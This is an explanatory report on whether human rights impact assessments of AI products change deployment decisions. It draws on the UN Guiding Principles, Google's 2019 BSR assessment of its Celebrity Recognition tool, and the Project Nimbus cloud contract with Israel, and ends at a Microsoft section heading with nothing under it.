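# Do human rights impact assessments of AI products change what gets deployed?

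## What a human rights impact assessment is, and what counts as changing a deployment

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study of how a product, a contract or a move into a new market could harm people's rights, with recommendations on what to do about it. Companies often pay an outside firm to carry one out. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all commissioned them, and Dutch public bodies have tried a related method on their own algorithms. The question is whether these assessments alter, restrict or stop the deployment of AI systems. The documented cases support a limited yes. Assessments have restricted who could use a product and for what, mainly when they were done before release. Refusals and withdrawals have more often resulted from internal reviews, trials or outside pressure. Google also signed one large cloud contract without the limits its consultant had advised.

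### The UN Guiding Principles

Most company assessments follow the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations published in 2011. The Principles apply to companies of every size, wherever they operate, but are not legally binding. National legislatures and courts still decide legal liability.

Principles 17 to 21 set out human rights due diligence as a continuing process with four parts. A company first assesses which harms it may be involved in, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting the people it may affect (Principle 18). It then acts on the findings by making someone at the right level responsible for them and providing a budget and decision process that make a response possible (Principle 19). It tracks whether the response worked, using indicators and feedback from the people affected (Principle 20). It also tells outsiders what it did, with formal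 reports where the risk of severe harm is high (Principle 21).

An HRIA covers only the assessment part of due diligence, so a company can commission a thorough one and still fail at due diligence. A company can also carry out due diligence without an HRIA. In *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities*, written for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Kernell and Veiberg (2020) point out that the Guiding Principles require due diligence but not HRIAs as such. They treat the HRIA as a tool for situations where a company has already identified a heightened risk.

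Under the United Nations text, companies should assess human rights impacts before a new activity or business relationship, before major decisions such as a product launch or market entry, when conditions in a country change, and periodically after that. Due diligence should start as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk. This matters for a company selling AI because, once it has signed a contract, its power to refuse a customer's request depends on those terms.

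Under Principle 14, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is for the person who suffers it), its scope (how many people suffer it) and whether anyone can put it right. Suppose a company offers police forces a face-matching service in which an officer uploads a photograph and the software returns the most similar faces from a database. A false match that leads to an arrest is grave for the person arrested, even if it happens to few people. The police can release and compensate that person, but they cannot give back the days in a cell or a job lost in the meantime. Where a company cannot tackle every harm at once, Principle 24 puts the most severe ones first, together with those that delay would make irreversible. The ranking is based on harm to people, not on risk to the company's revenue or reputation.

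What a company should do about a harm also depends on how it is involved.

- It *causes* a harm through its own conduct. If the face-matching company fills its database with photographs taken from social media without consent, the invasion of privacy is its own doing, and it should stop.
- It *contributes* when its conduct helps someone else do harm. If it sets the software to return weak matches as though they were solid leads, and officers arrest the wrong person, it should end its own contribution and use whatever leverage it has over the police to reduce the harm that remains.
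- It is *directly linked* to a harm when it has not contributed but a customer does harm with its product, for instance when a force breaks the terms of sale and uses an accurate service to identify people at a peaceful protest.

Direct linkage leaves the most room for judgement. The company should weigh its leverage, the severity of the abuse, how crucial the customer is to its business, and whether leaving would hurt people. If it has no leverage and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship. If it stays, it should be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm and accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

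Technology companies tend to contribute to harm or be directly linked to it, rather than cause it themselves. *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* draws on this experience. It is an essay from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), the consultancy that has carried out many of the sector's assessments. BSR's staff often finish a study of a technology company thinking that the companies using the technology need an assessment too. The plainest instruction in the Guiding Principles, to stop causing harm, is therefore seldom enough to determine what an AI vendor should do, and much depends on how the vendor judges its own leverage.

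### From commission to publication

The company whose product is under study usually commissions the assessment, and chooses and pays the assessor. Public bodies that buy or use digital systems can also commission one. In *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, a study for the digital rights group Access Now, Nonnecke and Dawson (2022) discuss algorithmic impact assessments, which are closely related. They warn that technology firms will probably run most of these themselves, because they know their systems best, and so will have an outsized say over what the assessments include.

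There is no single correct procedure, but BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) describes one that its consultants and others commonly follow. The first of its seven steps is to set the scope, which can be a whole technology, one product, one use, one customer or a single sale. The scope affects how specific the findings can be. A study of face-matching software in general will produce general warnings about privacy and discrimination, while a study of its sale to a particular police force can examine what photographs that force holds, whom it stops most often and what an officer must do before acting on a match. The next step is to secure "buy-in", which means making sure that the teams who will have to use the findings know about the study and take part in it.

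The assessors then read product documents, technical test results, academic work, press coverage and reports from civil society. They interview company staff and, where they can, outside experts, advocacy groups and people the product may affect. BSR acknowledges that reaching affected people directly is difficult. Practitioners use "human rights assessment" as the broad term and generally keep "human rights *impact* assessment" for studies that go deeper and engage affected people directly. In the police example, those people would include anyone the software had wrongly matched, few of whom are likely to be customers of the vendor or known to it.

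Using this material, the assessors go through the internationally recognised human rights one by one and record how the product could affect each. They rate the severity of each harm by its scope, scale and remediability, then rate its likelihood. BSR calls the combination "salience". Some assessors score harms in a spreadsheet, though BSR describes the exercise as closer to art than science and warns against letting scores override judgement. The ratings are most uncertain for new products, because nobody yet knows who will use them or for what.

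An assessment ends with recommendations, which depend on how the company is involved in each harm and how much leverage it has. Several of BSR's assessments have recommended "allow lists" and "block lists", which define who may or may not use a product. Such advice directly concerns deployment, and an outsider can check whether the company followed it.

The company may then accept a recommendation, weaken it, decline it or not respond at all, and the Guiding Principles don't specify what form a response must take. To connect findings to decisions, BSR suggests an internal committee with the power to require particular safeguards or make go/no-go decisions, which are formal decisions on whether a system may be launched, sold or kept in use. BSR also stresses in its guide that an in-depth study must come early enough to influence the decision. It acknowledges that timing is difficult, because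 safeguards are easier to build early in development, but some risks only become visible once the product has taken shape.

Most assessments in the technology sector stay private. Under Principle 21, a company should disclose enough for outsiders to judge its response to a harm, but it may protect legitimate commercial confidentiality and has no duty to release the assessment. Nonnecke and Dawson give the example of Microsoft, which publishes an annual human rights report but does not have to detail the safeguards it adopted or how it handled feedback from civil society. According to BSR, as of February 2025 no company had fully published any of the many standalone AI assessments that BSR and others had conducted. The closest was a 2019 study for Google, which had its executive summary published.

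The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their social conduct, examined 200 technology companies in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* and found that 77 had published AI principles. None showed proof of comprehensive HRIAs on the AI systems it developed, bought or used, and only Microsoft's commissioned study of technology licensed to law enforcement came close. The Alliance repeated the finding in July 2026 in *AI governance at a crossroads*. Because the Alliance measured disclosure, its finding doesn't establish that companies skipped the assessments, and BSR's account suggests that large companies have been doing them for years. But without disclosure, outsiders can rarely compare what an assessor advised with what the company did.

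### Related assessments

Several other procedures resemble an HRIA, and companies and officials sometimes use the names loosely.

- An HRIA, in the sense used so far, examines the effects of a product, practice or strategy on the whole range of human rights, and is usually voluntary.
- Human rights due diligence is the continuing process around it; the OECD, in its guidance on responsible AI, counts six steps, adding company policy at the start and remedy for those harmed at the end.
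- A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is the study that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires of certain deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their professional work, before they first use a high-risk system.
- A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the study that EU data protection law requires before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk.

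The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the most widely used in practice, and regulators can punish companies for not doing one. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) cites a fine on Spain's football league for introducing biometric identification in stadiums, allegedly without first doing a DPIA. The league contested the fine. But a DPIA is narrower than a human rights impact assessment. Nonnecke and Dawson note that it applies mainly where a system uses personal data, so it can miss a dangerous AI controller in a power grid, and that it focuses more on individuals than on groups.

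### A scale of outcomes

"Did the assessment change anything?" is too loose a question, since a new training course is a change of sorts. The possible results run from nothing at all to the end of the product. For the invented face-matching service they would look like this:

| Outcome | What the company does with the face-matching service |
|---|---|
| No change | Sells it to any police force that wants it, as planned |
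| New policies or training only | Publishes a human rights policy and trains its sales staff, then sells the same service to the same forces |
| Limits on customers or uses | Sells only to approved forces, or forbids searches of protest crowds by contract |
| A change of design | Removes the ability to search live video, or makes the software withhold weak matches |
| Delay or partial withdrawal | Holds back the launch until accuracy tests are complete, or pulls the service from one country |
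| Refusal or full withdrawal | Declines to sell to police at all, or cancels existing contracts and shuts the service down |

Policies and training alone do not count as a changed deployment, because the same customers end up with the same product. If they later lead to limits, those limits count as the change. Contractual limits depend on the vendor noticing when a customer breaks them. BSR observes that technology companies often lack the data to spot misuse, and that looking for it can intrude on users' privacy. A design change does not rely on the customer's good behaviour in the same way, since a police force cannot search live video with software that lacks that function.

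The scale measures how much a deployment changed, not whether the company made the right choice. Limits may be enough for a service with modest risks, but other uses require refusal. The expert working group behind the UN Human Rights Council report lists remote real-time facial recognition and predictive policing among the practices that are incompatible with human rights and need international prohibition. The scale also doesn't measure the wider effects of a change. Vendors often argue that if they refuse a sale, a competitor will make it, and BSR takes this argument seriously for facial recognition. This is a reason to doubt that one company's refusal protects anyone, but the refusal still counts as a changed deployment.

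An assessment rarely ends in a simple go or no-go, in the experience of Faris Natour, who advises companies on human rights and AI at the consultancy Article One Advisors. Runyon (2026), in *Human Layer of AI*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, reports his view that companies more often go ahead with safeguards, or go ahead but stay ready to pull back. This is one adviser's impression, with no count of cases behind it, and consultants have an interest in presenting their work as compatible with a launch. Still, it is a good reason not to look only for cancelled products. Decisions to go ahead with safeguards will be the hardest to interpret, since they can mean a redesigned product or an unchanged one with a new paragraph in its terms of use. Nonnecke and Dawson want an algorithmic assessment to be able to end a project when adequate safeguards are impossible.

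### When the assessment deserves the credit

Suppose the face-matching company commissions a study and drops live video search some months later. Three checks help show whether the study contributed to that decision.

An assessment can change a deployment decision only if it comes before that decision. If engineers cut a feature in December, a January report recommending the cut did not cause it. The decision can come after launch, since an assessment of a product already on sale can lead the company to restrict it. In that case, the assessment only has to come before the restriction.

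A document should also connect the recommendation to the action. This could be a published response, a committee record or an internal email that later became public. A company's later statement that an assessment "informed" its approach is weaker evidence, particularly if the statement does not name the recommendation or the change.

Other possible causes also need weighing. Perhaps a newspaper reported a wrongful arrest that February, staff signed a petition, a legislature moved to ban live facial recognition, or the feature cost too much to run. These causes can combine with an assessment. A consultant's warning may go unused for a year until bad press gives someone inside the company a reason to act on it. The report is then partly responsible for the change, though it probably would have changed nothing alone.

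Secrecy makes all of this harder and biases the record in both directions. Companies choose which assessments to publish and have an incentive to choose flattering ones. But a product that a company quietly dropped after a bad assessment may never have been announced, so outsiders wouldn't know to count it.

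## Google's celebrity recognition tool, assessed before release

The 2019 study for Google, of which only the executive summary is public, assessed a tool for naming famous people in film and video. Google announced the tool, Celebrity Recognition, on 30 October 2019 as a feature of two existing cloud services, Cloud Vision for images and Video Intelligence for footage. Customers called it from their own software through an application programming interface (API). A broadcaster could send in a film and get back the names of the celebrities in each scene or frame. The service compared the faces with a database of images that Google had licensed.

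Media companies wanted the tool because their archives were hard to search. Barnes and Schwartz (2019) explained in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* that video is almost unsearchable until someone tags it, which is slow and expensive. With the tool, a studio could find every scene with a particular actor. The tool's list of celebrities included thousands of actors and athletes from around the world.

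Google paid BSR to study the human rights risks while its engineers were still developing the product, and BSR kept editorial control over the contents. The four-page summary, BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), begins with the lack of an agreed definition of "celebrity". Google had to decide whose faces went into the database, and a loose definition could include children or people who had never agreed to it. BSR also pointed out that celebrities face much more harassment than most private individuals. It considered mainstream film much less risky than news, user-generated video or security camera footage. BSR expected governments to make more demands to cut or blur politically active performers once they learned that media companies could locate a person in their archives.

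### BSR's advice and Google's response

The summary sets most of BSR's recommendations to Google beside the company's response:

| BSR's recommendation | Google's stated intention | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Service terms that restrict the content customers may analyse and that address copyright, hate speech, child rights, surveillance and censorship | Allow only professionally filmed media that the customer owns or has adequate consent to use; apply existing acceptable use policies | Contract |
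| A narrow definition of celebrity, covering only people who have deliberately sought a role in public life | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention | Design |
| An opt-out for celebrities | Let celebrities request removal from the database | Design |
| An approval process that defines who may buy the tool | Sell only to entertainment, media and sports companies that declare an allowable use and agree to analyse only professionally filmed media | Control on sales |
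| Regular discussions with customers about real uses and possible misuse | None given | Monitoring |
| Guidance and training for customers | None given | Training |

The definition and the opt-out affected the design because they determined whose faces the software could recognise. Celebrities had to request the opt-out themselves, which required knowing that the tool existed. Google placed the request form in the API's technical documentation, where few actors are likely to look.

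The rule about professionally filmed media was a contract term. Google described no technical check on where footage came from, so a customer who broke the rule and uploaded security-camera video would probably still have got results. Because the tool named only people on Google's list, that customer might have tracked a film star through a shopping centre but could not have tracked an ordinary shopper.

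Google staff reviewed each customer that applied for access, and Google Cloud then opened the feature only to the approved customer's project. A company that failed the review could not get access by ignoring the terms.

Customers could not add anyone to the celebrity list, even for private use. This important restriction does not appear among BSR's published recommendations. Without it, a customer could have added photographs of its own employees, or of protesters, and used the tool for general facial recognition. BSR may have proposed the restriction in the full assessment. But BSR described the product from the outset as using a database that Google licensed, so the engineers may well have planned a closed list before the assessment began.

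### What appeared in the contract

BSR wrote only that Google "intends" to carry out each of the four measures. But Google had already put the definition of a celebrity into its updated terms on launch day, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud launches celebrity recognition service*. By March 2020, a clause in Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2020) restricted customers to professionally filmed media and to people who met the definition, and banned any use for surveillance. The surveillance ban went slightly further than the summary, in which Google offered no specific ban and referred to its general policies.

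BSR had also advised Google to address hate speech, child rights and censorship in the product's own terms, but the clause mentions none of them. Google left those subjects to the policies that covered all its cloud customers. The definition also set no minimum age, so a child actor could have met it, even though BSR had named the inclusion of children as a risk.

The clause also gave Google no special means of enforcement. The same document protected Google more strongly against commercial rivals. It required customers of Google's machine-learning services to help confirm that they were not using those services to build a competing product, and it let Google cut them off on suspicion alone. The celebrity clause included neither power, though Google could presumably have relied on its general agreement with a customer.

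The approval process also existed, but the application form asked only for a work email address, a company name, a project ID and whether the applicant was acting for another media company. It did not ask what the applicant wanted to do with the tool. Google had said that customers would have to declare an allowable use, so if its staff asked about this, they did so later in the review.

### How much credit the assessment deserves

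The timing supports the view that the assessment affected the product, because BSR's advice came before the first sale. BSR worked with the product team during development, and the summary and the launch both date from October 2019. In a later blog post, *Respecting rights*, Google said it commissioned the assessment even earlier, before it created the tool.

The documents also support this. An outsider can read a recommendation alongside Google's response, then find matching words in a contract five months later. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019), published on launch day, lists the terms, the definition, the opt-out and the approval process as BSR recommendations that Google had adopted before release. Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee have all worked for BSR, which sells this kind of work, so their account is not independent. But the contract is separate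 evidence, and it matches their account of the terms and the definition.

Other causes are harder to rule out. Google's senior executives had already decided in 2018 against selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes how they advised the cloud team to pursue narrow products instead, so the tool's narrow scope did not originate with BSR. Some of the limits also made commercial sense. Film studios own professionally filmed media, and a company that licenses its database images has a reason to keep the list short. Because BSR worked so closely with the product team, some of its recommendations may have recorded what the engineers already planned. An outsider would need the product plan from before BSR started to distinguish BSR's ideas from the engineers', and Google has not released it.

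VentureBeat reported that Amazon told customers to use its celebrity detection only where they expected a known celebrity to appear, but did not require them to pass a review. Microsoft claimed that its generally available service could recognise a million celebrities, including people from business and politics. Companies could evidently sell such a tool without Google's restrictions, so Google chose to impose them. It is unclear from this comparison whether Google did so because of BSR or because of its own earlier caution.

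The assessment probably helped settle who counted as a celebrity, who could buy the tool and what they could do with it. On the scale of outcomes, this combines limits on customers and uses with some design changes. BSR did not decide whether the tool should exist. None of its published recommendations was to withhold it, and the cloud team needed approval from a council of senior executives before release. This matches the procedure outlined in Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, in which outside human rights experts advise on adjustments while Google's own reviewers or executives decide whether to go ahead.

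### Accuracy and use after launch

BSR did not examine data on how well the tool performed, which Google reviewed separately. BSR warned that such a product might recognise people of some races more accurately than others, but without those data it could not judge whether this one did. Google wrote in its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) that it had carried out "extensive fairness testing" on the tool, but it gave no results.

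Google also knew little about what customers did with the tool once they had access. BSR acknowledged that this made it hard to tell whether customers were keeping to the terms, so it recommended the regular discussions with them. Those discussions were the main check on the contractual limits, but they are one of the two recommendations for which BSR recorded no response. In its 2020 case study, Google did not report how many applicants it had turned away, how many celebrities had opted out or whether it had caught anyone misusing the tool.

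Because only a summary of BSR's assessment was published, readers can't fully check Google's account of it in the case study. Google wrote that the product team had adopted BSR's recommendations, including a grievance mechanism, a way for people to complain about misuse. But in the summary, BSR addressed that recommendation to the media companies that would use the tool, reasoning that celebrities would find it easier to complain to them than to Google. The full assessment may contain a second version aimed at Google, or Google may have described the advice loosely. Google also said the assessment had highlighted the risk of surveillance, which the summary covers in only a few words.

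The claim that the tool became safer rests largely on BSR's judgement. In its summary, BSR described the result as a product with a lower risk to human rights, and its staff wrote "significantly lower" in their launch-day post. They did not describe the riskier product they were comparing it with. The available evidence is much stronger on what Google changed than on how much harm the changes prevented.

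### The shutdown

Google no longer offers Celebrity Recognition. Google Cloud announced the end of the image version on 16 September 2024 and switched it off a year later. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* gives the same dates for the video version. Google did not explain the decision. Nothing connects the shutdown to an assessment from almost six years earlier, so it should not count as an effect of the assessment.

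Google no longer sells the tool, but its 2026 Google Cloud terms still contain a weaker version of the contract clause. They restrict the feature to celebrities in professionally filmed media and ban surveillance, but no longer define a celebrity. If Google removed the definition while the tool was on sale, customers lost the contractual test of whom they could search for, although the closed list would still have limited their searches.

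In September 2026 Google announced that it would end the whole Video Intelligence service and advised customers to move to Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. Google Cloud's developer guide *Image understanding* warns that Gemini models "aren't meant to be used to identify people who aren't celebrities". The warning does not define a celebrity or mention an opt-out or customer approval. Google may restrict this use of Gemini elsewhere, but the safeguards that BSR helped to shape belonged to one product, and an assessment of that product does not bind Google when a broader one takes over the same work.

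### An easy case?

Shareholders in Alphabet, Google's parent company, have argued that Google assessed the wrong product. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI-Driven Advertising Practices* (2024) contrasts the celebrity recognition assessment with Google's targeted advertising, which affects billions of people and supplies most of the company's revenue. The investors wanted Google to give its targeted advertising the same scrutiny. According to Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks*, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education had filed a proposal for such an assessment three years in a row.

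Their complaint has merit. The celebrity tool was a minor product for a few vetted customers, and its sales were probably tiny compared with Google's advertising business. The team that built it welcomed the consultants, and executives had already decided to be cautious. Google gave up little by agreeing to the limits, which mostly excluded uses that film studios didn't need.

The argument for starting with a product like this is that its design was still open. Google had to define "celebrity" before it could fill the database, so advice on the definition came when Google could still easily follow it. It could also require customers to be approved from launch, because nobody was using the tool yet. If it had introduced the same review two years later, it would have had to re-examine existing customers and perhaps cut some of them off. Advertising is at the other extreme because a vast number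 of advertisers already depend on the current system. An assessment there would cover far more serious harms, but each recommendation would take away something that advertisers already pay for.

That explains why Google followed BSR's advice, but the investors are concerned about what Google does when a recommendation is expensive, and the celebrity tool offers almost no evidence on that. Google's Nimbus cloud contract is a better test because it involved a government customer and much more money.

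## Google's Nimbus cloud contract, signed without the limits its consultant advised

Under Project Nimbus, Israeli ministries and other public bodies rent computing power, storage and software from Google and Amazon. Google announced its part in the $1.2 billion contract in May 2021. The customers include the Ministry of Defence and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet), which handles domestic intelligence. Google's services range from videoconferencing to AI tools that detect objects in images and video.

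BSR, which had assessed the celebrity tool, also vetted this deal while Google was considering it. Its assessment is unpublished, so the evidence comes from internal Google documents that reached journalists. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* first described them in December 2024, and The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* later added many of the contract terms that had worried Google's staff. Neither outlet explains how BSR did the work or whom it interviewed, and the assessment may have been something quicker than a full HRIA.

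### The advice before the bid

In January 2021 Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the deal for the company's executives. They warned that Israel could use Google's cloud to violate human rights, including in the West Bank, and that the deal could damage Google's reputation. They advised the cloud division to secure further assurances against such use before going ahead. The Intercept could not establish whether Google ever received those assurances.

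BSR's advice was more specific. The table sets the recommendations that The New York Times reported beside the outcome, which draws on both outlets.

| BSR's recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Withhold AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers | Google made its full suite of AI tools available to state customers, including the Ministry of Defence |
| Carry out due diligence to check that customers use the services as intended | Google accepted "very limited visibility" into their use |
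| Write Google's AI Principles into the contract, so that Israel commits not to use Nimbus for surveillance, for weapons or to harm people | Israel did not add them, but accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms |

Google adopted its AI Principles after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. Google could rewrite the principles at any time. Putting them in the contract would have bound the customer as well and fixed their wording for the length of the contract.

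According to the Times, Google had withheld AI from military customers in other countries but did not do so in Israel. The consultant's advice was therefore workable, at least where a contract allowed it.

Under the plan in the January report, Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract, with full knowledge of the risks, before the company submitted its proposal. The Intercept does not confirm that he did, and Google did not make him available for comment. Google won the contract about three months after the report. If the company followed the plan, the warnings reached an executive who could have refused the deal, so an unread report does not explain the outcome.

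Google expected $1.26 billion in revenue over seven years. The largest share, an estimated $525 million, would come from the Ministry of Defence. (The January report's higher estimate, $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, also counted sales to Israeli banks and companies.) These were small sums for a company with sales of $258 billion in 2021, but Google Cloud was struggling to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft, and the contract gave it credibility with military and intelligence buyers. BSR's first recommendation would have put restrictions on sales to those buyers.

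### Terms that the customer had written

Because the government sets the main terms of a public tender, Google's staff were assessing conditions they had not drafted. Besides the limited visibility, they found that Google could not restrict which services or data the government moved to the cloud, even for the Ministry of Defence or Shin Bet. Customers could use Google's services for any purpose that did not break the law applying to them. Israel would have exclusive jurisdiction over the contract.

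If an army unit uploaded photographs taken at checkpoints and sorted them with Google's image tools, Google might never find out. If it did, it would have to argue that the unit had broken an applicable law or a rule in the contract. It could not object merely because the work was military or the photographs were sensitive.

The passages The Intercept quotes do not expressly require Google to offer AI tools to the military, but The Intercept found it unclear how the company could have followed BSR's advice under such terms.

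After Google won the contract, its staff wrote a second report, in which they noted that Israel could keep the contract running for up to 23 years and that Google would have little power to leave it. Where Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading most favourable to the government would apply. Google also had to consult the Israeli authorities, and sometimes get their approval, before answering law enforcement requests for data. Its staff recognised that this could put the company in breach of international law.

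Such terms are hard to reconcile with due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles. A supplier can't track the effects of its services if it can't see how they are used, and it can't easily respond to a harm when the customer may use them for almost anything. Google had also made it difficult for itself to end the relationship, which is the last resort for a company without leverage. In the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*, the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who reviewed parts of the documents, argues that Google's inability to carry out periodic checks "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". The war in Gaza began more than two years after Google won the contract, so a single assessment in 2021 could not have covered the risks that followed.

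By January 2021, Google needed Israel's consent to impose any limits BSR recommended. With the celebrity tool, Google had written the terms and chosen its customers. When Israel did not add the AI Principles to the Nimbus contract, Google had to decide whether to accept it without them.

A consultant who recommends a safeguard that the customer can veto should also advise what to do if the customer vetoes it. Neither outlet reports that BSR told Google to stay out of the tender unless Israel accepted the limits BSR recommended, though BSR may have done so in the unpublished assessment. Without such a condition, a company can accept the advice in principle, fail to get the limits into the contract, and sign anyway.

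An earlier assessment might have had more effect. Google could have adopted a general rule on which AI services it would sell to armed forces before it considered any particular tender. Its sales staff would then have known which contracts they could not bid for, although executives could still have made an exception for an attractive one.

### Google's defence and the adjusted terms

Google disputes that Nimbus lets Israel use its cloud without restriction. In a statement quoted in *Internal Google documents reveal concerns about its cloud contract with Israel* (Calma, 2024), the company says that the contract covers work Israeli government ministries run on its commercial cloud, that the ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services".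 Google told the Times that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes compliance with its AI Principles, and it has denied that its technology plays a role in the conflict.

The internal documents support part of this defence. Google's staff expected Nimbus to handle unclassified work for the Ministry of Defence and Shin Bet, while a second contract, code-named "Natrolite", would cover classified work. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite.

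But unclassified work can still be military. Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive government information they could not share with the rest of the company and would train with Israeli security agencies. The Intercept has separately reported that Israeli arms manufacturers must buy their cloud services through Nimbus. When asked how this fitted its position on weapons, Google repeated its statement. The phrase "not directed at" describes the purpose of the work, and a customer could depart from that purpose without breaking any rule unless the contract forbade it.

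Outsiders cannot read the terms that determine whether the contract forbids it. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that Google's general cloud terms would prohibit uses leading to injury, death or the loss of rights. But contract documents show that Nimbus runs on "Adjusted Terms of Service" that Google and the Israeli government drafted together, and that no other terms apply. Israel's finance ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms are confidential. A Google spokesperson said that nothing had changed, but declined to discuss the terms. The adjusted terms may still include the general prohibitions, but neither party has shown that they do.

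Google's right to suspend customers who breach its terms of service or acceptable use policy is the best evidence that it kept some control. The policy bans violating other people's legal rights, which could in principle cover serious abuses. But Google's staff seem to have read the policy mainly as a rule against illegal content and computer viruses. They rated the risk of a breach as relatively low because the Israeli government "should not be posting harmful content itself".

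Shortly after Google won the contract, reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether the company could ever stop serving the government. He said the tender requirements ruled this out. His answer is consistent with the suspension right if Google may suspend one agency for breaking the rules but may not cut off the whole state. Google would still have to learn of a breach before it could act, which would be difficult because it had agreed to see very little.

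The suspension right is at most a weak contractual limit on the scale of outcomes. BSR's reported recommendations do not include it, though BSR's warnings may have encouraged Google to ask for it. Israel's military got the AI tools that BSR had wanted Google to withhold, so the assessment had no effect on its main point.

Evidence of how the military then used Nimbus is mostly second-hand. Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), a filing by an investor critical of the contract, cites a UN special rapporteur's finding that Nimbus supplied essential cloud and AI infrastructure when the army's own system failed after October 2023, and reporting that Google expanded its services to the army during the war. In November 2026, Perspektif's *İsrail'in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon'un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) relayed a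 *Guardian* investigation that found the army had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition. BSR's advice was meant to prevent this sort of use, but the photographs were on Amazon's servers, so the finding is not evidence of how the army used Google's.

### The AI Principles without their prohibitions

In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms from its AI Principles. The old version had also ruled out any technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights. In the new version, Google promises due diligence to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and generally accepted standards of human rights and international law.

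NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights almost meaningless. That is a little harsh, since a company that did thorough due diligence could still turn down a harmful contract. But the old wording gave staff and outsiders something definite to check a contract against. Under the new wording, Google can approve a surveillance product after weighing the risks, and outsiders who disagree can't point to a rule it broke.

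The change also shows why BSR wanted the principles in the Nimbus contract. If Israel had agreed to them in 2021, the bans would presumably have continued to bind it even after Google removed them from its own principles. A consultant making the same recommendation today would need to spell out the bans, because the principles no longer contain them.

Google has since taken on more military work. In 2026 it made a deal with the Pentagon after hundreds of employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the company's AI laboratory, resigned over its military contracts. Staff protests helped end Google's part in Project Maven, where the company let its contract expire in 2019, but they have had no visible effect on Nimbus. After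 sit-ins at two offices in April 2024, police arrested nine protesters and Google fired about 50 workers.

### The shareholder votes

In 2025, some investors sought the scrutiny that the contract made difficult by asking Alphabet's board to commission an independent report on its due diligence in conflict-affected and high-risk areas. According to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*, the report would have examined how Alphabet determines whether customers' use of its technology for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights harms. The board opposed the proposal, citing its existing oversight, the UN Guiding Principles and the AI Principles, from which Google had just removed the prohibitions.

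Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) records 562 million votes for the proposal and 11.9 billion against, or about 4.5% in favor. At the same meeting, a proposal for an HRIA of Google's targeted advertising received about 14%, so opposition to human rights assessments in general doesn't fully explain the low figure. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, had recommended voting against the due diligence report.

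In June 2026, a differently worded proposal, Proposal 11, asked the board itself to report on the legal, reputational and other risks to Alphabet from gaps in its oversight of customer data, including the risk that governments would use its cloud for surveillance or targeting. It was about risk to the company rather than harm to people. Nimbus has custom contract terms, and the proposal's supporters complained, in text published by the investor coalition ICCR, that Alphabet's disclosures did not discuss how "custom contracting terms" could increase risk.

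*World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed Proposal 11. Alphabet replied that it already had a robust framework for privacy and security and disclosed enough about it. ADL, a Jewish civil rights group, and JLens, an investment adviser, objected that the proposal named only Israel's contract and gave little weight to the contract's civilian uses. The objection about singling out Israel has some force because Alphabet has other military customers, but the report investors requested would have covered governments everywhere.

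Support for Proposal 11 rose to 6%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, control more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so no proposal can pass if both oppose it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that Proposal 11 would have received 18.5% without those shares, assuming all their holders voted against it. That would still have been a clear defeat. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) cautions that the share structure makes other investors' support look weaker than it is.

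Both proposals asked only for a report, so neither would have changed Nimbus. Nolan still described Nimbus as a current contract in June 2026, and neither her article nor Zevin Asset Management's May filing mentions any change to its terms. Microsoft, which is not a Nimbus supplier, cut off an Israeli military customer in September 2025.

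## Microsoft's assessment of police uses and its later cut-off of an Israeli military customer

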